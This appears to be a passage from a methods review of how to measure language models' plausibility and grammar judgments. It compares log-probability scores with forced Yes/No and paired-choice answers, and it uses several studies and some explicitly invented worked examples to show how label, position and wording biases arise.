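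This reversal is the basis of Hasan and colleagues' July 2026 test of inferences with probability words. They wrote 14,320 prompts from thirteen patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. For example, inferring that Savir is probably at the party is valid from "Savir must be at the party" but invalid from "Savir might be at the party". An affirmative question asks whether the conclusion is true and a negated one asks whether it is false, so Yes is correct for two of the four combinations of validity and polarity. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the 29 models, with the correct answer in brackets.

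| Model | Valid, affirmative (Yes) | Valid, negated (No) | Invalid, affirmative (No) | Invalid, negated (Yes) | Overall | Lower per-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 54.8 | 9.5 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 40.6 | 86.3 | 90.9 | 16.9 | 60.7 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.2 | 62.0 | 44.9 | 22.4 | 61.5 | 51.8 |

Granite and Gemma have almost the same overall accuracy, but Granite is right on 88.6% of the questions whose answer is No and only 28.7% of those whose answer is Yes, while Gemma is right on 53.5% and 51.8%. Overall accuracy hides this difference because high accuracy on one answer makes up for low accuracy on the other. It also depends on how many valid and invalid inferences the test contains. The competence floor avoids both problems by using only the lower of the two accuracies, which a model can't raise by favoring one answer.

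Of the 29 models, 15 leaned toward Yes and 14 toward No. The direction can differ within a family, as Qwen3 0.6B leaned strongly toward Yes and Qwen3 4B strongly toward No. It can also depend on the items, since 28 of the 29 models leaned toward Yes on the easiest pattern, from "probably" to "might", but they split about evenly on the two hardest. Bhatt and Ivanova, by contrast, found a moderate lean toward No in all 12 of their models on Yes/No questions.

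Restricting a model's answers can also hide how it would normally reply. When Qwen3 4B could reply freely, up to 96% of its replies were unusable, so Hasan and colleagues restricted its output to Yes or No. They argue that the restriction can't have created the model's lean toward No because both answers remained available. However, it may have forced the model to choose between two words it would rarely have written, and that choice is weak evidence of how it would answer a user.

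Negation was not the main source of the leans. With affirmative questions alone, 10 of the 29 models scored above 50% on the lower accuracy, compared with 9 on the full set. But the wording of the negation had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Yes to 23.5% of questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 84.5% of the matching questions with "not correct" or "not valid". For Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 10.0% to 66.4%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like an invitation to agree, and "Is this event not plausible?" may too.

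### Labels and positions

Most of the evidence on labels and positions comes from multiple-choice tests. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct option in each position from A to D on the MMLU exam and measured accuracy at each one. For direct answers in English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, to 5.1 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap can also vary by language. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

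These gaps combine the effect of the label D with the effect of being the last option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* acknowledges the same limit in a similar test from 2025, where some models avoided D. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study that found that labels mattered more than positions and another that found a preference for A in 43 models even when the options were in random order. Shuffling the options can't show which effect is larger if the label A always stays at the top.

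The researcher separates the effects in a paired-choice prompt by also reversing the labels, so that option 2 appears above option 1. Here d is the preference for the arrow sentence, ℓ is the bias toward label 1, and p is the bias toward the first position. All four margins below are invented, and the first two come from the earlier archer example.

| Printed first | Printed second | Margin for the arrow sentence | Value |
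|---|---|---|---|
| 1: arrow | 2: interview | d + ℓ + p | 2.08 |
| 1: interview | 2: arrow | d − ℓ − p | −0.69 |
| 2: arrow | 1: interview | d − ℓ + p | −0.09 |
| 2: interview | 1: arrow | d + ℓ − p | 1.48 |

The average of all four margins gives d = 0.69, as before. Adding the two margins in which the arrow has label 1, subtracting the other two and dividing by four gives ℓ = 1.09. The same calculation for position gives p = 0.30. So most of the 1.39 bias in the original example comes from the label. The two ordinary orders are enough to estimate d, and the reversed labels are needed only to find the cause of the bias.

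Examples in the prompt can also add bias. In Li and colleagues' test, five worked examples widened the gap for Qwen3 1.7B from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, isolated this effect with 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" answer. Accuracy should have been about 25%, but when the researchers put the correct answer in the same position in the question and its five examples, some of the 13 models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

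Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the whole answer, which a separate program matched to the closest option. Median accuracy on nonsense fell by 12.5 to 52 points, and several models came close to 25%. The options still appear in a particular order, so that order has to vary. A plausibility study could run a similar check by offering the same sentence as both options, since any consistent preference must then come from the format.

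### The wording of the criterion

"Plausible", "likely" and "makes sense" don't mean quite the same thing. An archer releasing an interview makes sense if the archer is also a journalist, but it isn't likely. To test how the choice of word affects the answer, the researcher changes only that word and keeps the sentence, the polarity and the answer options the same.

Kauf and colleagues used "is plausible" in their main prompts and report the same pattern of results with "makes sense" and "is likely". This is some of the most direct evidence on whether the wording matters, because the items are plausibility pairs. It is reassuring but fairly weak, since two of their three model families performed at chance on every main prompt, which left little room for a different wording to lower their scores. Similar average scores could also hide changes on individual sentences, where the criteria should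 differ.

A definition can change the criterion too. One of Kauf and colleagues' Yes/No prompts defines a completely plausible sentence as one describing something that commonly occurs in the real world. Under that definition, a possible but rare event should count as less plausible than it might if the prompt asked whether the sentence "makes sense". If the researcher plans to compare the answers with human ratings, the model and the people should get the same criterion and definition.

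### Splitting a Yes/No bias into its parts

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varies several of these features together. The study has 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differ mostly in reasoning settings. It uses 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice someone for the greater good, and the main analysis includes 18 of them.

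The method starts with two questions about the same course of action, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when Yes means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the action when No means endorsing it. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that always endorses the action has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so its stance is 1 and its bias 0. A model that always answers Yes has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so its stance is 0 and its bias 1.

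Huang then prints the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes", and calculates the bias for each:

word effect = ½ × (bias with Yes first + bias with No first)

position effect = ½ × (bias with Yes first − bias with No first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 when Yes was printed first, close to the extreme of −1. This was the sum of a word effect of −0.70, toward No, and a position effect of −0.21, toward the option printed last. Only 43% of the planned sets of matched answers for this model were complete, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

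The word effect still combines a preference for the word itself with any preference for affirming, because answering Yes also affirms what the question proposes. Huang calls the preference for affirming "verdict attachment" and measures it with neutral labels. The prompt defines A as yes and B as no, or the reverse, and Huang varies this key along with the polarity and the printed order. Averaging over all eight combinations cancels the label and position effects.

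Verdict attachment was close to zero for Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning it was +0.42, but its word effect in the Yes/No format was only −0.03. If the model is equally drawn to affirming in both formats, an opposite pull of about −0.45 toward the word No must have offset it. A researcher who reversed the polarity and the order but used only Yes and No would have seen almost no bias.

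That result depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang fully reworded the question to ask about the opposite action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its word effect changed from −0.03 to −0.29. The sizes of these biases therefore depend on the prompts as well as the model.

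Huang used two other methods that avoid the Yes/No format. One estimated each stance from ratings. In the other, models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it. About 97.5% of the free answers contained a clear decision, and these decisions agreed well with the ratings across dilemmas (median correlation 0.87). Free answers would suit plausibility judgments when an interface returns only text.

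Because the items are moral judgments, the biases may differ in size and direction for plausibility. The method still applies, since it depends on how the prompts are arranged and not on their subject. The bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and disappeared where its stance was strong. If plausibility works the same way, the format will change the answers most for borderline sentences such as "The actor won the battle", and a test containing only absurd sentences could miss the bias.

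### A small crossed design

A researcher can separate the main effects with eight prompts per sentence, one for each combination of polarity, printed order and label set (Yes/No or A/B). The margins below are invented. Each is the log-probability of the answer that means "plausible" minus that of the answer that means "implausible". For the question "Is this event implausible?", the margin is the log-probability of No minus that of Yes.

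| Question | Options as printed | Arrow | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible? | Yes or No | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Plausible? | No or Yes | 0.11 | −0.36 |
| Implausible? | Yes or No | −0.09 | −0.56 |
| Implausible? | No or Yes | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Plausible? | A for yes, B for no | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| Plausible? | A for no, B for yes | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Implausible? | B for yes, A for no | −0.38 | −0.85 |
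| Implausible? | B for no, A for yes | −0.02 | −0.49 |

The top row is the ordinary prompt, which again gives Yes for both sentences. To estimate an effect within one label set, the researcher adds the margins of the prompts where that effect would favour "plausible", subtracts the margins of the other prompts, and divides by four. These are the results for the arrow sentence.

| Effect | Label set | Calculation | Result |
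|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the sentence | Yes/No | (0.69 + 0.11 − 0.09 + 0.49) / 4 | 0.30 |
| Word Yes and affirming, combined | Yes/No | (0.69 + 0.11 + 0.09 − 0.49) / 4 | 0.10 |
| First position | Yes/No | (0.69 − 0.11 + 0.09 + 0.49) / 4 | 0.29 |
| Judgment of the sentence | A/B | (1.02 + 0.58 − 0.38 − 0.02) / 4 | 0.30 |
| Affirming | A/B | (1.02 + 0.58 + 0.38 + 0.02) / 4 | 0.50 |
| First position | A/B | (1.02 − 0.58 + 0.38 − 0.02) / 4 | 0.20 |
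| Label A | A/B | (1.02 − 0.58 − 0.38 + 0.02) / 4 | 0.02 |

The largest bias is toward affirming, at 0.50. It barely shows in the Yes/No prompts, where affirming and the word Yes have a combined effect of only 0.10. If affirming has the same effect in both label sets, the word Yes must contribute 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, which favors No. The model also has a moderate preference for the first option and practically none for the label A. The biases are the same for the interview sentence, but the model's judgment of it is −0.17. With the biases removed, the model correctly judges the arrow sentence plausible and the interview sentence implausible.

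If the interface returns only text, you can still see part of this by counting the answers. In the Yes/No prompts, the model chooses the first option in 7 of 8 answers and Yes in 5. In the A/B prompts, it affirms the question all 8 times, choosing A in 4 answers and the first option in 4. The counts don't show the weaker position effect in the A/B prompts. A real test would need many more sentences.

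The four A/B prompts are enough only if the effects add together without interacting. For example, a preference for A that appears only when A comes first would distort the other estimates. Four more prompts with the opposite key would complete all eight A/B combinations, as in Huang's study, and let the researcher check for such interactions.

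## Tests of both measures on the same sentences

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 used both measures to test the same models on the same plausibility items, and log-probabilities were more accurate than forced answers in nearly all their comparisons. The models are now old, and the size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers scored the answers.

### Hu and Levy's design

Hu and Levy presented their comparison at a conference in December 2023. They tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI. Of the OpenAI models, text-curie-001 was a version of GPT-3 that mainly predicted text, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI had trained further. ChatGPT and GPT-4 already existed, but OpenAI's interface didn't return token probabilities for its chat models.

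Each model did four tasks, of which only the second tests plausibility.

| Task | Items | Log-probability measure | What the prompts ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Log-probability of the true last word | Which word comes next |
| Word comparison (plausibility) | The 395 archer pairs | Which of two last words is more probable | Which of the two words is more likely to come next |
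| Sentence judgment (grammar) | 735 pairs | Which sentence has the higher string probability | Whether one sentence is good English, Yes or No |
| Sentence comparison (grammar) | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which of two sentences is better, 1 or 2 |

There were three prompts for each task. For the archer pair they work like this:

- The simple question asks which word is most likely to come next, names "arrow" and "interview", and then gives the unfinished sentence. The scored word directly follows "The archer released the".
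- The instruction is almost the same, but it opens by telling the model that it is a helpful writing assistant.
- The complex question gives the unfinished sentence first, then asks about the two words and ends with "Answer:". The scored word follows that label.

Asking the simple question is therefore close to taking an ordinary log-probability measurement with extra context in front. Only the complex question has the usual form of a question followed by an answer.

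None of the three prompts mentions plausibility, so they don't test whether a model can apply the word "plausible", though the archer pairs do test knowledge of plausible events. Kauf and colleagues point out that asking which word is most likely to come next restates the task that models learn in training.

### Results on the plausibility pairs

In Hu and Levy's experiments, the log-probability measure was nearly always the most accurate of the four methods. The exception on the archer pairs was the complex question, on which both GPT-3.5 models did relatively well.

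Hu and Levy also checked whether the measures agree about the size of each preference. For every pair they calculated two differences:

direct difference = log P(arrow | unfinished sentence) − log P(interview | unfinished sentence)

prompted difference = log P(arrow | prompt) − log P(interview | prompt)

They then correlated the two across the 395 pairs.

| Model | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
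|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 small | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| text-curie-001 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Hu and Levy conclude that the measures agree less as the prompt moves away from next-word prediction. The averages fit this, but the two GPT-3.5 models' answers to the complex question matched their log-probabilities better than their answers to the simple one did. Perhaps further training had made these models better at answering a real question, while the simple prompt oddly mixes a question with a sentence to complete. For text-curie-001, the correlation on the complex question was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

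The two measures can favour the same words even when their correlation is low. If both favour the plausible word in every pair, both have an accuracy of 100%, but their correlation is zero if the sizes of their preferences are unrelated.

### Grammar pairs, alone and side by side

The correlations were much lower on the two grammar tasks. These are averages over all six models.

| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
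|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison (plausibility) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgment (grammar) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison (grammar) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy attribute the decline to the growing distance from next-word prediction. Word frequency and token count may also contribute. In the first two tasks, both measures score the same words, so a common word or one with fewer tokens has the same advantage in both, which raises the correlation. In the grammar tasks, the log-probability measure scores sentences and the prompts score labels such as Yes or 1, so this shared advantage disappears.

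For sentence judgment, Hu and Levy subtracted the log-probability of Yes after the bad sentence from that after the good one. This cancels any constant bias toward Yes, so such a bias can't explain the low correlations. For sentence comparison, the average combines four models with correlations between 0.39 and 0.49 and two, the smallest Flan-T5 and text-curie-001, with correlations that were zero or negative. The four better models' answers were closer to the log-probabilities when the prompt showed both sentences than when it asked about one, as their correlations for sentence judgment were between 0.19 and 0.40.

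Every model that performed above chance was also more accurate on the prompts when it saw both sentences of a pair than when it judged them one at a time. The log-probability scores are identical in the two tasks because both use the same comparison of string probabilities. Hu and Levy take the improvement as evidence that minimal pairs help reveal what a model has learned.

However, the single-sentence answers also had to meet a harder scoring rule, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from seeing both sentences.

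The clearest result in favour of prompts comes from a preliminary test in Mandarin Chinese. Hu and Levy tested text-davinci-003 on minimal pairs covering both grammar and meaning. Its accuracy was about 0.8 when both sentences were in the prompt, against 0.6 for string probability. They suggest that OpenAI had optimised the model for English, so it may have scored lone Chinese sentences poorly, and that the Chinese text of the prompt may have helped. Log-probability clearly isn't always the more accurate measure, though a test of one model can't confirm their explanation.

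### Base and instruction-tuned models on role swaps

In November 2024, Kauf and colleagues published a comparison that is directly about plausibility. Their first experiment covers more than 2,000 sentences and uses the same six versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT as their test of plausibility in context. The sentences come from the archer set and from a collection of 391 items in which two nouns swap places, each written in both the active and the passive voice ("The laptop was bought by the teacher").

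The log-probability score is the sum over the whole sentence. These are its accuracies, with the accuracy of people's average ratings for comparison.

| Pairs | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Falcon base | Falcon tuned | MPT base | MPT tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people swap roles (nanny, boy) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Person and object swap roles (teacher, laptop) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
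| Typical or untypical object (award, battle) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

All six models do well when an object takes a role that only a person can have, or when one object is more typical than another. They do much worse when two people swap roles. The fact that laptops don't buy things is enough to reject "The laptop bought the teacher." The two sentences about the nanny and the boy use the same words, and judging them requires knowledge of which person is more likely to teach the other. The gap between the best model and people is 0.13 on pairs with swapped roles and at most 0.06 on the other two kinds.

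Kauf and colleagues also gave the models four prompts, with instructions similar to those that people had received. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all of them. Mistral's performance depended heavily on the prompt, including on the pairs where two people swap roles.

| Measure | Chance level given | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 50% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Paired choice, 1 or 2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
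| Yes/No, with a definition of "plausible" | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Yes/No, short question | 25% | 0.14 | 0.46 |

For the instruction-tuned version, the paired-choice prompt beats log-probability by 0.11, which is about three standard errors. It beats the base version's log-probabilities by only 0.02, which is well within the error. The same prompt failed with Falcon and MPT, so a researcher who used only the instruction-tuned model and this prompt would wrongly conclude that asking generally works better. Kauf and colleagues don't mention reversing the order of the two sentences, so a preference for one label or position may have affected the paired-choice scores.

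### What the Mistral scores mean

Kauf and colleagues cite the Mistral results as evidence that prompting is brittle, meaning that a small change to the prompt can greatly change the result. This is probably right, but the scores in the table are not directly comparable because they follow different rules.

The short Yes/No question has the strictest scoring rule, which requires both answers in a pair to be right. Kauf and colleagues cite Hu and Levy for this rule, but Hu and Levy reported balanced accuracy.

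The instruction-tuned version's 0.46 is well above the 25% expected from guessing. Every pair with two right answers also meets the paired criterion, under which this version could score higher than log-probability. If the model gave the same answer to both sentences in the other 54% of pairs, its paired score could be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.00, depending on the margins in those pairs. If the margins favoured the plausible sentence in half of them, the score would be 0.73, the same as for log-probability. The base version's 0.14 is even less informative about its margins, since its paired score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.00.

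The longer Yes/No prompt has a chance level of 50%, but the paper doesn't make clear whether its score counts single answers or compares margins. If it counts single answers, a score of exactly 0.50 in both versions could come from a model that always answers Yes. The same behavior would score 0 on the short question.

A smaller problem with ratings is that ties count as errors, because a pair counts as right only when the plausible sentence gets the higher rating. If a model picked at random from the seven ratings, the two sentences would tie in 1/7 of pairs and the plausible one would be rated higher in 3/7, or 43%. The base version's 0.46 is close to this chance level, and the instruction-tuned version's 0.61 is further above chance than it appears in the table.

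Results would probably still vary somewhat between prompts under a common rule. The paired-choice score and the log-probability score both depend on a preference within a pair, but they rank the two versions of Mistral in opposite orders.

### Friends, enemies and a preference for context 1

In two studies by an overlapping group of researchers, the plausibility of a sentence depends on the sentence before it. The smaller study, *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, which Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues presented at a symposium in 2024, used 175 items about social relations. An item might combine the contexts "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben" with the target sentence "Aalok and Ben are friends" or a matching one about enemies. The log-probability measure compares the same target after each context, so the effects of its length and word frequencies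 cancel.

In the paired-choice prompt, the model sees both contexts and one target and picks the context that makes more sense, 1 or 2. In the rating prompt, it rates each combination separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracies, measured against people's choices.

| Model | Paired choice | Rating | Log-probability | Times context 1 chosen, out of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 176 |
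| MPT 7B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 346 |
| MPT 7B chat | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 334 |
| MPT 30B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 294 |
| MPT 30B chat | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 336 |

The last column shows why the MPT models are at chance on paired choice. The base 7B model chose context 1 almost every time, although context 2 was right in about half the cases. The same model's log-probabilities favored the right context 79% of the time.

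Ivanova and colleagues also counted how often the paired choices and the ratings favoured the same context. The two agreed 96% of the time for people and 83% for MPT 7B. The model chose context 1 in 346 of 350 cases, and its ratings favoured context 1 in 290. Two unrelated sets of answers with those totals would agree 82% of the time. The model rated each combination alone, so a preference for a position can't explain why the ratings favoured context 1 so often. Many of the ratings were probably tied, with ties counted for context 1.

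### A larger test with worked examples

The larger study, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), has 4,374 items in 11 areas of everyday knowledge, from social relations to the properties of materials. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns left or right, and the model has to identify which turn puts the piano on his right. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters.

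This study addresses two objections to the others, that they used small models and gave no examples in their prompts. Its prompts included two worked examples, and software restricted the answers to the allowed numbers. Ivanova and colleagues chose this set-up because it was the most accurate of those they tried. Log-probability still did better in nearly all cases, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

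The scoring was also more lenient toward constant answers. A model received half a point for each target sentence it matched to the right context, and half credit when its two ratings were tied, so a model that gave the same answer throughout scored 50%. Many did this, for example by answering "1" to every item. When Ivanova and colleagues counted ties as errors, the rating accuracy of Llama 3 70B, the best model on this prompt, was 59%. MPT 7B's was 2%, although its log-probability accuracy was 73%. Random ratings on a five-point scale would score 40% under the stricter rule, and only Llama 3 70B and Mixtral (51%) scored higher than that among the 12 models listed.

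The best model, the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B, reached 80% accuracy when scored by log-probabilities, compared with 95% for people. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 86% on social interactions but 62% on spatial relations, where people scored 96%. Models can therefore score poorly on questions that people find easy, and log-probabilities may be a poor measure even when they are the better of the two.

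### What instruction tuning does to log-probabilities

Developers now release most models in an instruction-tuned form, so it matters whether instruction tuning makes log-probability a worse measure. In Kauf and colleagues' results, the base version is more accurate in five of nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned version is more accurate in one, and the two are equal in three. Only three of the differences are statistically significant. Base Mistral is more accurate when two people swap roles, base Falcon is more accurate when a person and an object swap roles, and instruction-tuned Mistral is more accurate on the archer set.

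Most of the loss comes from sentences in the active voice. In Kauf and colleagues' statistical model, the advantage of the base versions has a coefficient of 0.36 for active sentences and −0.01, or practically no difference, for passive ones. They don't explain why tuning should affect only the active voice, which is more common.

Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues became more cautious in describing this result. In the first version of their study, *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024), they wrote that log-probabilities perform worse in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The final version concludes that tuning generally doesn't change how well log-probabilities track plausibility, though it sometimes makes them worse. They also presented the experiment at the 2024 workshop of the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA).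 That abstract, which kept the earlier title, describes the tuned models as similar or slightly worse. It adds GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, as a baseline. It isn't an independent replication, because the sentences and the other models are the same.

Ivanova and colleagues' results point slightly the other way. The table gives log-probability accuracy for each base model and a further-trained version of it.

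| Test | Model | Base | Further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social relations, 175 items | MPT 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Social relations, 175 items | MPT 30B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| EWoK, 4,374 items | MPT 7B | 0.733 | 0.751 |
| EWoK, 4,374 items | MPT 30B | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| EWoK, 4,374 items | Falcon 7B | 0.723 | 0.717 |
| EWoK, 4,374 items | Falcon 40B | 0.783 | 0.801 |
| EWoK, 4,374 items | Gemma 2B | 0.678 | 0.654 |
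| EWoK, 4,374 items | Gemma 7B | 0.714 | 0.720 |

Accuracy rises in six rows and falls in two, but the changes are small. EWoK has five versions that differ only in details such as names, objects and places, and a single model's accuracy can vary by up to 0.07 between them. In five of the six EWoK pairs, the base model's accuracy range overlaps with the further-trained model's. The MPT results don't strictly conflict with Kauf and colleagues', because the tests used different further-trained versions, one for chat and one for following instructions.

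These studies give little reason to avoid instruction-tuned models when scoring by log-probability. The exception is pairs in which two people swap roles, where Mistral lost 0.09 and Falcon 0.05. A researcher working with such pairs should also test the base version if the developer has released it.

### Limits of these designs

The test items suit log-probability, because minimal pairs avoid its main weaknesses. Hu and Levy also restricted BLiMP, one of their two grammar collections, to items that allow a comparison of whole-sentence probabilities. Nobody selected items because Yes/No questions work well on them. So the results don't show that log-probability would do better on unpaired sentences of different lengths. Hu and Levy also note that some questions are hard to turn into a probability comparison, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed.

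Falcon and MPT may have answered Kauf and colleagues' prompts at chance level because they couldn't judge plausibility when asked, or because they couldn't handle any question in that format. An easy control question, such as which of two sentences mentions a laptop, would help to separate these explanations. If a model also gets the control question wrong, its answers about plausibility are weak evidence of whether it can judge plausibility. This is partly why Hu and Levy don't accept a failed prompt as conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

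Hu and Levy also used only three prompts per task, and Kauf and colleagues only four, without worked examples, so a better prompt may exist for any of these models. If a researcher tries twenty prompts and reports the best, that prompt's score will be partly luck, so researchers should choose the prompt using a separate set of items. Measuring log-probability doesn't require this search, which is a practical advantage even where a good prompt could work as well as log-probability.

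EWoK's worked examples weaken the objection but don't remove it. Ivanova and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, chose only further-trained models that work without a chat template, and did not let the models reason step by step before answering. Kauf and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters because their computing resources were limited, and they expected that larger models might come closer to human accuracy.

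## Larger models and unusual text

The advantage of log-probabilities over forced answers shrinks as models grow, and in some large models it reverses. Small models may have the knowledge but lack the skills to answer a question about it. Log-probabilities may become less reliable when the text is unusual.

### Task demands

To answer "Which sentence describes the more plausible event, 1 or 2?", a model has to interpret the question, keep track of both sentences, judge which event is more plausible, and give the matching label. Only the judgment depends on what the model knows about events. Hu and Frank (2024) call the other requirements auxiliary task demands in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where a child who has the ability being tested may still fail because the question is confusing or there is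 too much to remember.

Making a test harder is different from adding a demand to it. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into a story adds a demand, because the child also has to work out what to calculate. Similarly, the pair about the nanny and the boy is a harder test of plausibility than the pair about the teacher and the laptop, while the instruction "Respond with 1 or 2" adds a demand to both.

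Models can have trouble matching an answer to its label even when the answer is obvious. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, includes the item "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four lettered colours as options. The question states the answer, so a model that picks the wrong letter probably has trouble with the format.

### Hu and Frank's experiments

If task demands hide knowledge, they should hide more of it in weaker models. Hu and Frank tested this prediction with 13 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They measured each ability in two ways.

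| Ability | Lower demands | Higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number patterns | Compare the log-probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the log-probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Log-probability of the word after the passage | Log-probability of the word after a question about what comes next |
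| Judging grammar | Compare string probabilities | Paired-choice prompt |

Hu and Frank call the lower-demand method for number patterns and tempting answers "forced choice", although it doesn't ask the model for a label. In one of the tempting problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. The researcher checks only whether the model gives "$1.50" a higher log-probability than "$3", which leaves out all the other answers the model could give if it had to write its own.

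For tasks scored by accuracy, the gap between the methods is a difference in log-odds:

gap = log[a / (1 − a)] − log[b / (1 − b)]

Here a is the accuracy with lower demands and b the accuracy with higher demands. As an invented example, suppose a small model scores 80% by string probability and 52% on the prompt, and a large one scores 86% and 82%. The gap is then 1.31 for the small model and 0.30 for the large one.

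The gap tended to shrink as models got larger on all four tasks. This effect was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the tempting problems. However, the gap stayed roughly flat across the Pythia models, and it also stayed flat for OLMo on grammar. Neither family scored much above chance on the grammar prompt at any size, so the models may have been too weak for the gap to start shrinking.

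Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at different points in training, which keeps model size constant. On word prediction, the direct log-probability rose early and levelled off, while the log-probability after the question kept rising for longer. Partway through training, a model could therefore seem to lack an ability when tested with the question, even though the direct measure already detects it.

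None of the four tasks tests plausibility, and Hu and Frank used only one prompt for each of the two tasks that compare log-probabilities with questions. They also describe their notion of a task demand as informal. It predicts that task demands will hurt weaker models more, but it doesn't identify which step of answering goes wrong.

### Size or instruction tuning

Because Hu and Frank tested only base models, their results can't show what instruction tuning contributes. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, compared base and instruction-tuned models on 1,444 minimal pairs that test grammar and standard usage. They asked each paired-choice question with the sentences in both orders, averaged the two margins, and counted how often the model chose the same sentence both times. These are seven of their 19 models.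 Lapa is a version of Gemma 3 12B with further training on Ukrainian.

| Model | String probability | Paired choice | Same sentence in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.698 | 0.659 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.766 | 0.731 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.801 | 0.846 | 0.19 |
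| Lapa 12B, base | 0.889 | 0.758 | 0.00 |
| Lapa 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.886 | 0.986 | 0.57 |

Larger size helped only the instruction-tuned models. They chose the same sentence in both orders for more than half the pairs only when they had about 4 billion parameters or more. Base models of every size did so for less than 20% of the pairs.

The base Gemma's score of 0.846 suggests that the model already had much of the judgment being tested, but that its position bias hid it. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude instead that such a score mostly reflects the model's preference for one position. However, their scoring rule averages the two orders, which cancels the position bias, so even a weak preference for the standard sentence counts as correct. To choose the same sentence in both orders, the model needs a preference that outweighs the bias. This is why the base Gemma's answers followed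 position in most pairs, even though its margins favoured the standard sentence in 85% of all pairs.

The same point applies to Hu and Frank's grammar results. They also used both orders but scored each one separately, so a model whose bias outweighs its preference gets one order right and the other wrong, and scores 50%. Averaging the margins might have narrowed the gap they found in small models.

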